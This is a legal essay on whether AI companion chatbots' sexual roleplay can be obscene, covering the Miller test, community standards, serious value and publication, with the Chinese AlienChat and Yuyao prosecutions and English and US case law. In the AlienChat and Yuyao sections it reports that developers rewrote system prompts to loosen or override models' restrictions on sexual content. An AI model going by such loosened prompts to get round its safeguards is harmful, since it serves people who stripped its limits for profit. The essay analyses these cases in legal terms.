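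An examiner could also assess the character as the company offers it to everyone. The description and sample lines are fixed text, like a book on sale, and can be read before anyone starts a chat. If they invite sexual roleplay, they provide evidence about the product that no single user's conversation does. But the description is a small part of what people read, and the same character, such as a ship's navigator, may discuss star charts with one user and begin a love affair with another. The examiner would also have to read a sample of conversations, as investigators did with chat segments in the Chinese criminal case over AlienChat, a companion chatbot. The result would depend on which conversations were in the sample.

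The largest unit is the service. This suits rules about a whole business, such as the age-check laws that apply only when sexual material exceeds a third of a site's content. A regulator can also tell an app devoted to sexual roleplay from a general assistant more easily than it can read either one's conversations. But the service is far too large a unit for deciding whether a particular text is obscene. Kaplan could not have defended his book by selling inoffensive books alongside it at the Peek-A-Boo Bookstore. If that defence were allowed, a general assistant that answers millions of questions about homework would have an even stronger one.

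### A conversation of 200 turns

Suppose the passenger and the navigator from the earlier example, both adults, fall in love during the voyage. The user and the model write the story in 200 turns, over four sessions of 50. Twelve turns are explicit, all within one scene of 15 turns.

| Unit | Turns | Explicit turns | Explicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged turn | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The scene | 15 | 12 | 80% |
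| The session | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| The whole conversation | 200 | 12 | 6% |

For the character and the service, the share depends on what other people write. If a thousand other users each had a 200-turn conversation with the navigator and wrote nothing explicit, the character's share would be about 0.006%.

The Miller test sets no percentage threshold, but the choice of unit affects what a jury would consider. Suppose the jury finds the twelve turns patently offensive, and they describe conduct named in the state's statute. If the unit is one flagged turn, the jurors would probably also find that it appeals to a prurient interest. A defence lawyer would have trouble showing serious value in a few explicit paragraphs, so the turn could well be obscene.

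The outcome is harder to predict if the work is the scene, because three of its turns are not explicit and the other twelve may tell the reader something about the lovers that matters later. If the jurors read all 200 turns, a story about a sea voyage that includes a love affair, they could decide that its appeal as a whole is not prurient or that it has serious literary value. Either finding would protect the entire text, including the twelve explicit turns. This is roughly how the Supreme Court treated *Les Amants*.

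These figures also depend on seemingly minor choices about where the scene starts and whether to count turns or words. If the scene starts 25 turns earlier, at the captain's dinner, its explicit share falls from 80% to 30%. Counting words instead of turns can raise the share. If the explicit turns average 400 words and the others 50, the explicit share of the whole conversation rises from 6% to about 34%. That would exceed a one-third legal threshold, if a legislature ever applied one to conversations and chose to count words.

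### Deciding before the story ends

All of this assumes that the 200 turns already exist. The justices could watch *Les Amants* to the end, but an app has to show or withhold each reply while the story is still going on. Suppose the scene runs from turn 31 to turn 45, within the first session, and its last twelve turns are explicit. At the first explicit reply, turn 34, the explicit share of the conversation is 1 in 34, or about 3%. By turn 45 it is 27%. It falls to 6% only if the user continues to turn 200 without another such scene, and at turn 34 neither the user nor the company can know whether that will happen.

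The order of events matters too. If a user opens with the scene, the conversation is 80% explicit after 15 turns. That is the finished work if the user stops there, but if the user continues for another 185 turns, the same scene is only the opening of a long story.

Treating the whole conversation as the work is awkward for criminal law, because a company distributes each reply when it sends it. Whether the company committed a crime at turn 34 could then depend on what the user types a month later. A court could avoid this by judging the conversation as it stood when the company sent the reply. Similarly, a court fined the editors of *The Little Review* over an instalment of *Ulysses*, and a judge cleared the finished book in 1933, although he was also applying a more generous test.

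A filter cannot wait for the ending, because by then all the text would have been delivered. It can check each turn alone or together with the conversation so far. The second option is closer to the whole-work rule but still leaves out later turns. A developer might also use the system prompt and earlier turns to estimate where the story is heading. Twenty turns of careful plotting are some evidence that the user wants a novel, but the developer would then be judging a work that hasn't been written yet.

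### Can harmless filler protect an explicit passage?

One objection to using the whole conversation is that a user could hide explicit text in harmless filler. If the same twelve explicit turns were surrounded by 188 turns about chess openings, the explicit share would still be 6%, but it would be strange if the chess made the sexual passage lawful.

*Kois*, the source of the remark about Voltaire on the flyleaf that *Miller* later borrowed, contains a reply to this. The justices decided that the article was not "a mere vehicle" for the pictures, because it was about an arrest over similar pictures and so the pictures helped readers to understand it. Added matter therefore counts only if it is related to the rest. The chess is unrelated to the scene, and a court could leave it out and judge the scene without it. The voyage is related to the scene because the earlier turns explain how the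 lovers met and the later ones deal with what follows.

The reply is weaker against filler that stays on the subject. A user could have the model write 188 dull turns about the same two people on the same ship, and all of them would be at least loosely related to the scene. Such filler is harder to exclude because the Court gave "Sex Poem" credit for appearing among other poems without finding that they were related to it. A court would have to judge the quality of the writing, as Chief Justice Burger did in *Kaplan* when he dismissed the book's "tenuous 'plot'". To do that fairly, someone would have to read all 200 turns, including the 188 that nobody had objected to.

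## Who judges whether a private dialogue is offensive or has serious value?

Somebody who has read all 200 turns of the sea voyage still has to decide whether the explicit ones are offensive and whether the story has serious value. In an American criminal court, the same jurors decide both questions but apply different tests. They judge prurient appeal and offensiveness by community standards, meaning the views of the average person in their community. They judge serious value by what a reasonable person would find in the work, even if their neighbours would find none.

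### One jury, two yardsticks

The U.S. Supreme Court made the split explicit in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). In July 1983, detectives in Rockford, Illinois, bought magazines from Richard Pope and Michael Morrison, part-time clerks at two adult bookstores. At both trials, the judge told jurors to judge both offensiveness and value by the views of ordinary adults in the whole state, and both juries convicted. Justice White, writing for the majority, held that applying this standard to value was unconstitutional because a work's value does not "vary from community to community" with its local popularity. A footnote added that a work may qualify even if only a minority of the population sees serious value in it. The Court sent the case back rather than freeing the clerks, so that the Illinois court could decide whether any rational juror, properly instructed, could have found value in the magazines.

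Justice Stevens objected that reasonable people often disagree about a work's value, and that the majority had not told jurors what to do in that case. He would have protected any work in which *some* reasonable people could find serious value. Justice Scalia replied that some always could, since accomplished people had found "art in the replication of a soup can". Scalia joined the majority but thought there was "no use litigating" about taste. Justice Blackmun believed the majority opinion already protected a work that only a minority of reasonable people valued. Kinsley, an Ohio appeals judge and law professor, reports in *The Myth Revisited* (2026), a study of obscenity prosecutions, that the Court has not reviewed a case on the Miller test since.

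Community standards are awkward to apply to a text that a model wrote for one user. The average person in the user's town has never seen the conversation, so jurors have to imagine a local reaction, and they have to do it as a group. Kaplan's jurors heard his whole book read aloud in a courtroom, which is not how people usually read such books. Stevens, repeating an earlier dissent in *Pope*, warned that a juror may react one way to sexual material "in a completely private setting" and differently among other people, whose opinions put pressure on anyone who disagrees with the majority. The problem would be worse with a chat log, because the user wrote it without expecting anyone else to read it.

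Defence lawyers can try to show what a community does in private. In 2000 a jury in Provo, Utah, a very conservative area, took a few minutes to acquit a video shop owner. Researchers had shown that guests at the local Marriott hotel watched far more sexual films than he rented out. A chatbot company could produce better figures, because it could count the adults in a county who had asked for sexual roleplay. But people who read sexual material at home may still think nobody should sell it.

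The user is safer than the company, because *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material at home. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit applied that rule to AI-generated images of imaginary children and upheld the dismissal of a possession charge. The judges were uneasy about what image generators can now do but said that only the Supreme Court could change the rule. Anderegg still faced charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The possession ruling should also apply to a saved chat log, since the Court in *Stanley* referred to books as well as films.

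### Which community?

*Miller* allowed local standards because, in Chief Justice Burger's words, the nation was "simply too big and too diverse" for a single standard. This was tolerable for sellers who could choose where to mail their goods. Kendra Albert's *Imagine a Community* (2023) follows the rule as distribution moved to telephones and then the internet. In 1989 Sable, a company that sold recorded sexual messages by telephone, complained that it could not meet every locality's standards at once. The Supreme Court replied that Sable could hire operators to find out where callers were, or arrange to block calls from some areas.

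The issue returned in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), the challenge to COPA in which Justice Kennedy asked what the "whole" of a website was. The justices wrote several opinions and decided only that the use of community standards did not by itself make COPA invalid. Justices O'Connor and Breyer both favored a national standard for the internet. O'Connor's reason was that website owners, unlike Sable, could not control where their readers were. Breyer warned that "the most puritan of communities" would otherwise have "a heckler's Internet veto" over the rest of the country, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

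In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), which involved two men who sent obscene spam, the Ninth Circuit counted these separate opinions and concluded that a national standard applies to the internet, including e-mail. It upheld the convictions anyway. A year later, the Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Little*, an unpublished decision, and let jurors apply the standards of the Middle District of Florida. Albert thinks the Ninth Circuit probably misread *Ashcroft*, but its ruling is still the law in the western states. If a chatbot sent the same reply to users in San Diego and Tampa, a California jury would have to apply a national standard, while a Florida jury could apply its own district's.

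O'Connor's reason for a national standard may not help a chatbot company, which deals with one account at a time and often knows roughly where the user is. Its position is closer to Sable's, so a court could expect it to vary its replies by region. The company might well prefer one cautious setting for everybody. Justice Brennan warned of a similar result in 1974, when he wrote that local standards would push national distributors into "debilitating self-censorship".

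There may be no correct community standard, whatever the size of the community. In *The Problem of Obscenity*, Alan D. Miller uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's views into one. He sets out conditions that a community standard ought to satisfy and concludes that such standards "do not and cannot exist". His conclusion depends on accepting those conditions. A judge might also reply that twelve jurors need only agree on a verdict about one text, which doesn't require a general formula.

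These questions have stayed open partly because prosecutors rarely need the answers. The Laboratorium (2024), in a review of Albert's essay, compares the doctrine to rotten timbers that nobody notices because they bear no weight. Kinsley counts 309 federal obscenity indictments between 1996 and 2006, but finds that federal prosecutions over online adult content have vanished since 2015. State prosecutors now often use obscenity law against people who share intimate pictures without consent. In one Ohio case, a man privately e-mailed unsolicited sexual images of himself to three female colleagues. An adult who asks a chatbot for a love scene has chosen to receive it, so a prosecution over that private conversation is unlikely under current practice.

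Those habits could change. Candeub's *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age* (2026) calls for a revival of obscenity law and argues that motivated prosecutors could still win cases in conservative communities. Candeub is general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, though he writes in a personal capacity. He focuses mainly on pictures and accepts that *Miller* probably ended most censorship of writing with any claim to literary seriousness.

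### Community standards without a jury

In 2009, Facebook first published its rules on what users may post, calling them "community standards". Judd Hoffman, an American lawyer, helped draft them. Albert treats the name as a reference to obscenity law but leaves open whether the company intended it. The rules otherwise had little in common with obscenity law. In an obscenity trial, jurors from a particular place hear both sides argue about a particular text, and a higher court can review a conviction. Facebook applied one set of rules across many countries, without a jury to say what any community thought.

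Albert criticizes courts as well as platforms for using the word "community" to justify decisions that were neither predictable nor accountable. Since *Hamling v. United States* (1974), jurors have been allowed to use their own knowledge of local opinion, and the judge need not tell them which area counts as the community. The first part of the Miller test also has a built-in bias. In 1985 the Supreme Court defined prurient interest by contrast with "normal, healthy sexual desires", and into the 1990s some state courts found material about two men obscene when similar material about a man and a woman would hardly have caused a scandal.

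Albert quotes a Mastercard rule that forbids the sale of anything that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". The phrases come from the second and third parts of the Miller test, but the quoted clause leaves out community standards, the requirement to judge the work as a whole, and literary, political and scientific value. The owner of a companion app that takes subscriptions by card has a practical reason to satisfy Mastercard before worrying about a prosecutor. If Mastercard objects, the owner gets no jury and no published judgment explaining the decision.

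For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its own rules. It included its rule against erotica among the principles that people could plausibly consider subjective. Participants favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, according to LLMBase, and the company put off the change pending further research and product work. The survey brought in outside views, as a jury does, but participants ranked sample replies and did not hear arguments about a disputed text. OpenAI was also free to set their answer aside, whereas a judge cannot overturn a jury's acquittal.

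### Can a private dialogue have serious value?

Legal writing on AI and obscenity has concentrated on pictures. *Virtual Vice* (Wilder, 2026) is about AI-generated child pornography. Oswalt (2025) applies the Miller test to deepfakes, fake pictures of real people, and expects most pornographic ones to count as obscene because they are so graphic. How graphic a work is matters mainly to the first two parts of the test. For text, the third part, whether the work has serious value, is likely to matter more if Candeub is right about written works.

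Lawyers have argued more about whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output at all. In an introduction published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Aswad explains that some scholars base protection on users' rights to receive information and create their own speech, while others reject protection. After a federal judge declined to hold that a companion chatbot's replies were protected speech, the free-speech group FIRE argued for protection, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the government could otherwise control "what expressions users may create using AI". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to question whether words strung together are speech.

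If FIRE and TechFreedom are right, they have shown only that a state must satisfy the Miller test before banning a reply as obscene. Kaplan's book also consisted only of words, and that did not exempt it from obscenity law. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks similarly argues that calling something speech does not stop it from also being incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. A defendant would still need to argue that the reply has serious value.

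A prosecutor would probably start with the word "serious", since courts have often given credit for effort. The Supreme Court gave it to "Sex Poem" in *Kois*. *Do You Know It When You See It?* reports that the Second Circuit cleared the Swedish film *I Am Curious (Yellow)* partly because it "does strive to present these ideas artistically". It is not obvious that a model choosing likely tokens, or a user who types "go on", is striving for anything. The prosecutor could add that the law protects works of merit for the sake of a public exchange of ideas, and that a conversation with one reader contributes nothing to that exchange. And if a text has serious value whenever it mattered to the person who asked for it, the third part of the test would exclude hardly any private text. Scalia made much the same complaint about Stevens's proposal.

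The defence could answer that the Miller test concerns the work, and that none of its three parts refers to an author or a minimum number of readers. Emily Dickinson published only about ten of her poems, and the rest already had merit before her family found them. *Pope* supports this argument, since a work's value under that decision does not depend on how widely it is accepted, and recognition by a minority may be enough. The user is also an author, and someone who learns to write dialogue by taking turns with a model is practising a craft, even if the model writes better dialogue.

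Sex education is the easiest example to defend. An accurate explanation of contraception has scientific value when a nurse gives it, and it is just as accurate when a model does. A jury would seldom find it prurient. Exploring identity is harder to defend. A man who wonders whether he is gay might use a story to try out a relationship he has not dared to begin. Community standards may protect him least, given the history that Albert describes, so he would depend heavily on serious value, which jurors are supposed to judge without deferring to local opinion. But *Miller* does not list self-discovery as a kind of serious value, so his lawyer would have to fit it under one of the kinds it does list.

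The objection that there is no human author seems weaker to me, because it would also deny value to a good story written by a model. The objection that the test would exclude nothing is more serious. A court could answer it by considering what a reasonable stranger would find in the text and disregarding what it meant to the user. That approach would protect a well-made story with only one reader, but it might not protect a clumsy one that had helped somebody through a bad year.

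### One passage in three settings

Suppose a model writes a 200-word scene in which a widow in her fifties sleeps with a new partner for the first time since her husband's death. It is explicit enough to meet a state's definition of sexual conduct, and it ends with her surprise at not feeling guilty. The same words appear in a novel draft, a therapy exercise and a companion chat.

In the novel, the passage is in the twelfth chapter of a manuscript about a long marriage and its aftermath. The defence can point to a plot, and a critic can explain what the scene adds to it. The draft is unpublished, but that is not a major obstacle because the jurors can read it as it stands.

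In the therapy exercise, a client writes about the intimacy she fears, at her therapist's suggestion and with the model's help. Her two pages may be poor literature, so the defence would probably claim scientific value. The majority in *Arthur* made that claim harder by reasoning that research on a text can have value even if the text has none. A prosecutor could likewise argue that the treatment has value but the text does not. The client's better defence may be that two pages about grief and fear, taken as a whole, do not appeal to a prurient interest.

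In the companion chat, the user speaks as the widow and the model as her new partner, after months of talk about work, the weather and her late husband, with no planned story. If the work is the full chat history, the jurors may find in it much of what they found in the novel, but if it is only that evening's session, they will see a sexual encounter with little context. The prosecutor would add that the company sells the encounter itself, whereas the novelist is trying to sell a book.

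The same 200 words should be patently offensive in all three settings or in none, because the second part of the Miller test lacks the phrase "taken as a whole". The results differ only on prurient appeal and serious value. The absence of a human author can't explain the difference, because the model generated the words in every setting. Anyone who would protect the novel but not the chat needs another reason, such as the purpose of the exchange or its lack of structure.

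### Proving value takes witnesses and time

An American prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a work lacks serious value, though under *Kaplan* the work itself can be sufficient evidence. Defence experts have had mixed results. The Second Circuit relied on film critics and other witnesses when it cleared *I Am Curious (Yellow)*, but the film was held obscene in about half the jurisdictions where it played, according to *Do You Know It When You See It?* Maryland's highest court found the film's intellectual air "strained and contrived".

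Juries and judges disagreed just as sharply about the pornographic comedy *Deep Throat*. When defence witnesses in New York City praised its entertainment value, the judge remarked that the Romans had presumably been entertained by watching lions eat Christians. But a jury in Binghamton, New York, found that the film had "redeeming social value". Two First Amendment lawyers quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia complained that juries had reached opposite verdicts on a single film within weeks, in the same courthouse and before the same judge.

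England gives experts a more formal role. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, a publisher can defend an obscene work by proving that its publication was for the public good because it served science, literature, art, learning or "other objects of general concern". Either side may call experts on the work's merits. In 1960, prosecutors charged Penguin Books for publishing the unexpurgated *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and Penguin tested this defence. The jurors spent several days reading the novel, then heard thirty-five defence witnesses, including the novelist E. M. Forster and the Bishop of Woolwich. The prosecution called no literary expert. The jurors acquitted Penguin after about three hours and did not have to say whether they found the book harmless or thought its merits outweighed the harm.

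English judges later narrowed the defence in ways that would affect two of the uses described above. In *DPP v Jordan* (1977), the House of Lords refused to admit evidence that pornography had therapeutic benefits for some readers. The Court of Appeal ruled the following year that "learning" means the product of scholarship, which excludes sex education as such. An English court could therefore admit a critic's evidence on the merit of the widow's scene in the novel, but would probably exclude her therapist's evidence that the same scene helped her in the exercise.

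A chatbot has a few seconds to make the kind of judgment that took Penguin's jurors days. Its developer's policy may contain an exception for artistic or educational work, but the model has to apply it using only the conversation. If the user says that the scene is for a novel, the model usually can't check. It also can't call a critic as a witness, and nobody argues the other side. Experts can give evidence only if a case later reaches court, long after the user has received the reply. In January 2026, the Shanghai court hearing the AlienChat appeal was considering whether to appoint experts amid disputes over technical questions, according to MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026).

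## Who produces a chatbot's reply, and is it published if one person reads it?

Obscenity laws punish people for what they do with a text. Miller was prosecuted for mailing brochures, and Kaplan for selling a book over the counter. England's 1959 statute punishes anyone who "publishes" an obscene article, which includes selling, giving, lending or showing it. Chinese law punishes producing, copying, selling or disseminating obscene material for profit. If nobody has done any of these things, there is no crime, however offensive the text is.

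It is usually obvious who produced or sold obscene material, even when a machine helped make it. *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026), a report in the magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes a former restaurant worker named Chen who used an image generator to make sexual pictures of cartoon characters. Chen typed the prompts, picked and adjusted the results, and sold them in fans' chat groups for 5 to 20 yuan a set. In October 2026 a Chinese court convicted Chen and six people who had worked in a similar way of producing, copying, selling and disseminating obscene material for profit. All four verbs fit because Chen did everything except draw the pictures.

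A chatbot's reply is shaped by the company that trained the model, the people who wrote the system prompt and created the character, and the user whose message prompted it. A prosecutor has to decide which of them produced the text, and whether sending it to the one person who requested it counts as distribution. Both questions came up in the Chinese prosecution over AlienChat.

### AlienChat

AlienChat's developers began work on the app in Shanghai in May 2023 and released it the following month. They marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy, companionship and emotional support, according to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*. The app ran on language models from abroad, ranked its most popular characters and rewarded the people who wrote them. By April 2024, when police arrested two of the developers after complaints from users, it had about 116,000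 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received a prison sentence of four years and the other 18 months.

The 扬子晚报 newspaper report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026) gives the main statistical evidence. Investigators randomly picked 150 paying users and looked at 12,495 segments of their chats. The local police, who classify material in such cases instead of a jury, judged 3,618 segments (29%) obscene. Those segments came from 141 of the 150 users (94%).

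The second figure is good evidence about paying users. If the selection was random, the share among all 24,000 was probably between 89% and 97%. But we can't use the sample to estimate the share among the other 92,000 registered users. The share for the whole app could be anywhere from about 19%, if none of them ever had an obscene chat, to about 99%, if all of them did.

Paying users talked about other things too, since 71% of the segments were not obscene. One obscene segment was enough to put a user among the 141. The 29% figure pools everyone's chats, so a few very active users could account for much of it, and it depends on how investigators divided the conversations into segments. We can't tell from either figure whether the user or the character brought up sex.

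### Why the trial court called the developers producers

The trial court relied mainly on the system prompt, which the developers had repeatedly rewritten in ways that loosened the model's limits on sexual content. According to Cao, the court found that the model would not have kept generating obscene replies without these changes, and that the developers made the changes to help sexual conversations run smoothly, not to improve the model's performance.

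*China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the court also cited China's interim rules on generative AI for the principle that a provider is responsible as the producer of what its model generates. The developers had reviewed the characters' backgrounds but not the conversations. They had also skipped the security assessment that the rules required.

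Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, said his client had rewritten the prompt to make the characters livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou added that the foreign models were prone to sexual replies anyway and that users had steered the chats in that direction, according to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. He argued that the chats were private and had done little harm, and that the authorities should have warned a start-up before turning to criminal law. He pointed out that the app was already running when the interim rules appeared.

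The point about timing is weak because the app ran for about nine months after the government issued the rules in July 2023. Developers of companion chatbots now have more specific guidance. The law-firm article *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) explains that five government departments issued rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

To test the argument about the foreign models, Zhou asked the appeal court for an experiment on whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic replies. They almost certainly would not, since a model's output varies between runs, but a prompt can have a large effect without making the result certain. It would be more useful to send the same user messages to the model many times, with and without the rewritten prompt, and compare how often the replies are obscene. If the share rose from 5% to 60%, the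 rewriting would explain most of the obscene text. If it was already 50% without the rewritten prompt, Zhou would have a good case for blaming the foreign model.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornographic text. Since nobody had charged the users, he thought it questionable to punish the developers for helping them.

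Yan's objection assumes the users were the main producers. An improvised comedy show is a rough comparison. The audience shouts suggestions, but if the theatre has told its actors to perform whatever anyone suggests, most people would say the theatre produced the show. The comparison is weaker for a long roleplay, in which the user writes half the lines.

### Producing, disseminating or both?

Police, prosecutors and judges disagreed about what the developers had done. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026), a Beijing News report, traces the accusations against one developer, some of which included a separate offence, the illegal use of information networks.

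| Stage | Obscenity offence | Illegal use of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Police open the case | None | Yes |
| Police detain the developer | Producing | No |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating | Yes |
| Police hand the case to prosecutors | Producing | Yes |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating | No |
| Trial court convicts, September 2025 | Producing | No |
| Appeal court convicts, 3 December 2026 | Producing and disseminating | No |

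Each text went to one person in private, although "disseminating" seems a natural word for an app that sends text to paying customers. Zhang reports that the trial court accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination. It still considered the social harm serious, and it noted that the amount of obscene material, the number of members and the income were all far above the thresholds for a crime. The court convicted the developers of producing obscene material, so it did not have to show dissemination, but it did have to explain why the developers had produced text that a model wrote in reply to a user's message.

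Some Chinese lawyers thought it mattered little that the chats were private. Xu Hao, of the Beijing Jingsh Law Firm, told China Daily that a one-to-one chat may appear private while the model and the platform behind it are public. A film watched by 116,000 people is a single work with a large audience, whereas AlienChat sent its users different texts, each read by one person. Whether that is dissemination depends on whether a court counts the readers of each text or the customers of the service.

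The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January and 21 May 2026. In a final judgment on 3 December, it convicted both developers of producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left their sentences unchanged. The first reports gave the verdict without the court's reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges thought one reader was enough or considered the app's whole membership. Either way, a company in China can hardly expect the privacy of its chats to protect it from a charge of disseminating obscene material.

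A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, also treated developers as producers in 2026. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (Legal Daily 法治日报, 2026) describes a paid service that six people, including a former AI programmer at a large games company, launched in January 2025. Users picked a character, generated sexual chat text, and spent points on pictures. The defendants had altered the system prompt and overridden the model's built-in restrictions. The court gave them prison sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

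The Yuyao defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. The judge who handled the case explained "producing" as expressing ideas or feelings in obscene material by conceiving, designing or arranging it. By itself, that definition fits a user who plots a story at least as well as a developer who configures a model. The court's argument therefore depends on control, because a developer's control extends to every conversation while a user's is limited to one.

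The case is less informative about text, because the evidence was pictures. The service had generated more than 370,000 still images, and examiners judged over 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 to be obscene. The judge also said that sentencing in such cases should reflect whether the system generated material in bulk or on demand, and whether the exchange was public or closed. On that view, the privacy of a chat can reduce the punishment even if it does not prevent a conviction.

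### One reader is enough in England

English judges had already decided whether a private chat can be "published", in a case where both participants were human. Police found nine chat logs on the computer of a man the courts call GS. In them, he and one unidentified person exchanged fantasies about the sexual abuse of children. Both sides at his trial accepted that the fantasies did not refer to real events. Prosecutors charged him with nine counts of publishing an obscene article, one for each log.

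The trial judge stopped the case. He compared the chat to two people sharing their fantasies alone in a room, which he considered revolting but not a crime. Since only one person had received the messages and showed no sign of passing them on, he ruled that GS had committed no offence.

The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in February 2012. Lord Justice Richards said in *GS, R. v* (Richards, 2012) that the trial judge had confused publication with obscenity. The statute's list of ways to publish includes selling, giving and lending, all of which a person can do with a single recipient. It also includes transmitting electronic data, so GS had published his messages by sending them.

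Whether the messages were obscene depended on their effect on the person likely to read them. The English definition refers to material that tends to deprave and corrupt "persons", but the court held that this includes a single person. Richards wrote that it would be "extraordinary" if material escaped the law because it was likely to corrupt only one reader, who might be a young child. The court allowed a fresh trial.

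The ruling had some support in earlier cases. In *Regina v Perrin* (2002), one police officer's visit to a web page was enough to prove publication. After *GS*, the Crown Prosecution Service told The Register (2012) that the Act applies to anything published on the internet, "whether text, pictures or online chat".

English prosecutors still have to prove that the material could corrupt its actual reader, whereas American jurors consider an average person. Richards discussed a 1963 case in which a court quashed convictions for selling obscene articles to two police officers, because nothing showed that the officers were open to corruption. But in 1972 the House of Lords held that what a bookshop's regular customers bought could corrupt them further. A chatbot company therefore could not defend itself simply by saying that the user already enjoyed such material.

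When a company sends a chatbot's reply to a user in England, it transmits electronic data to somebody who is likely to read it. *GS* suggests that this is publication, even if the user never shows the reply to anyone else. The user's own messages are probably different, because a program cannot be depraved or corrupted. Unless an employee or somebody else is likely to read them, they have no reader whom they could affect, whereas GS and his correspondent each wrote for a human reader.

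### Keeping a text at home, and making one there

American law gives more protection to the reader, because in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court recognised a right to keep obscene material at home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in Stanley's home, and Georgia had convicted him of possessing them. The Court rejected Georgia's claim that it had a right to protect his mind from the effects of obscenity.

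The Court soon made clear that its decision protected Stanley but not his supplier. In 1973 it held that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to buy it, receive it as a gift, or carry it across state lines. In 1990 it allowed states to punish people for possessing pictures of the abuse of real children, even at home, because the aim was to protect the children rather than control the viewer's thoughts.

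A user who is legally allowed to keep a chat log can still face legal risk, because federal law also forbids knowingly receiving obscene material. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the case about anime-style drawings, the jury convicted the defendant of receiving them. On a phone, a user can receive material and begin keeping it within seconds.

*United States v. Anderegg* concerns a defendant accused of making the material at home rather than receiving it. The government alleges that Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual pictures of imaginary children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram.

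On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee 2026; full text at Law.co). Prosecutors tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet, but Judge Lee agreed with the trial judge that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Prosecutors also tried to confine *Stanley* to material about adults, but Lee read the decision as depending on where the material was, not on what it showed.

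The government also argued that offenders could use such pictures to groom children, that viewing them might make abuse seem normal, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that other pictures show real victims. Lee replied that the Supreme Court had rejected these arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*, and that the government had offered no better evidence of a link to abuse than it had then. The judges reviewed the research themselves and found the results inconclusive.

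The ruling left his other three charges in place. In a separate concurrence, Lee and Judge Kolar asked the Supreme Court for guidance on AI-generated images. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, Calvert (2026) also calls on the Court to clarify the law.

The Seventh Circuit's ruling may be of limited use to people who generate obscene pictures. Anyone who keeps such a picture on the computer that made it has also produced it, and the court did not consider production, which is a separate charge. Text is different because the federal statutes that cover writing deal mainly with moving and selling it.

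Anderegg is accused of both setting up the model and typing the prompts. In the services at issue in the Chinese cases, different people did these things, and the courts convicted those who had set up the model. None of the three prosecutions named the company that had trained the model.

### Is the reply anyone's speech?

If a chatbot's reply were not speech, an American state might be able to restrict it without meeting the Miller test. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida raised the possibility that such replies are not speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a civil case that was not about obscenity.

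Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, along with its founders and Google, which had invested in it. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Its lawyers pointed to earlier suits over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons and Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News.

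Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech, Legal Newsline reports. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She did not rule that it wasn't speech, so the company remained free to make a better argument later. She also let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive the replies, the Free Speech Center reports.

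Supporters of the order included TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic that had filed a brief in the case. The clinic argued that a model's output should not qualify as speech because it comes from statistical methods and has no human intent or expressive purpose. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling a mistake. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticizes Conway for giving the First Amendment only a "cursory analysis".

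If a company claims a chatbot's replies as its own speech, a prosecutor can more easily call the company their producer. The AlienChat defence instead attributed the sexual content to the users and the foreign model. TLPC's argument could help such a defendant, since it is odd to say that someone produced words that nobody intended. But a court could answer, as the Yuyao court did, that whoever controls the system is responsible for its output.

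Character Technologies could avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive the replies, because that argument does not require the company to be the speaker. The argument would be less useful to a company accused of obscenity, because in the Supreme Court's view the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to buy it.

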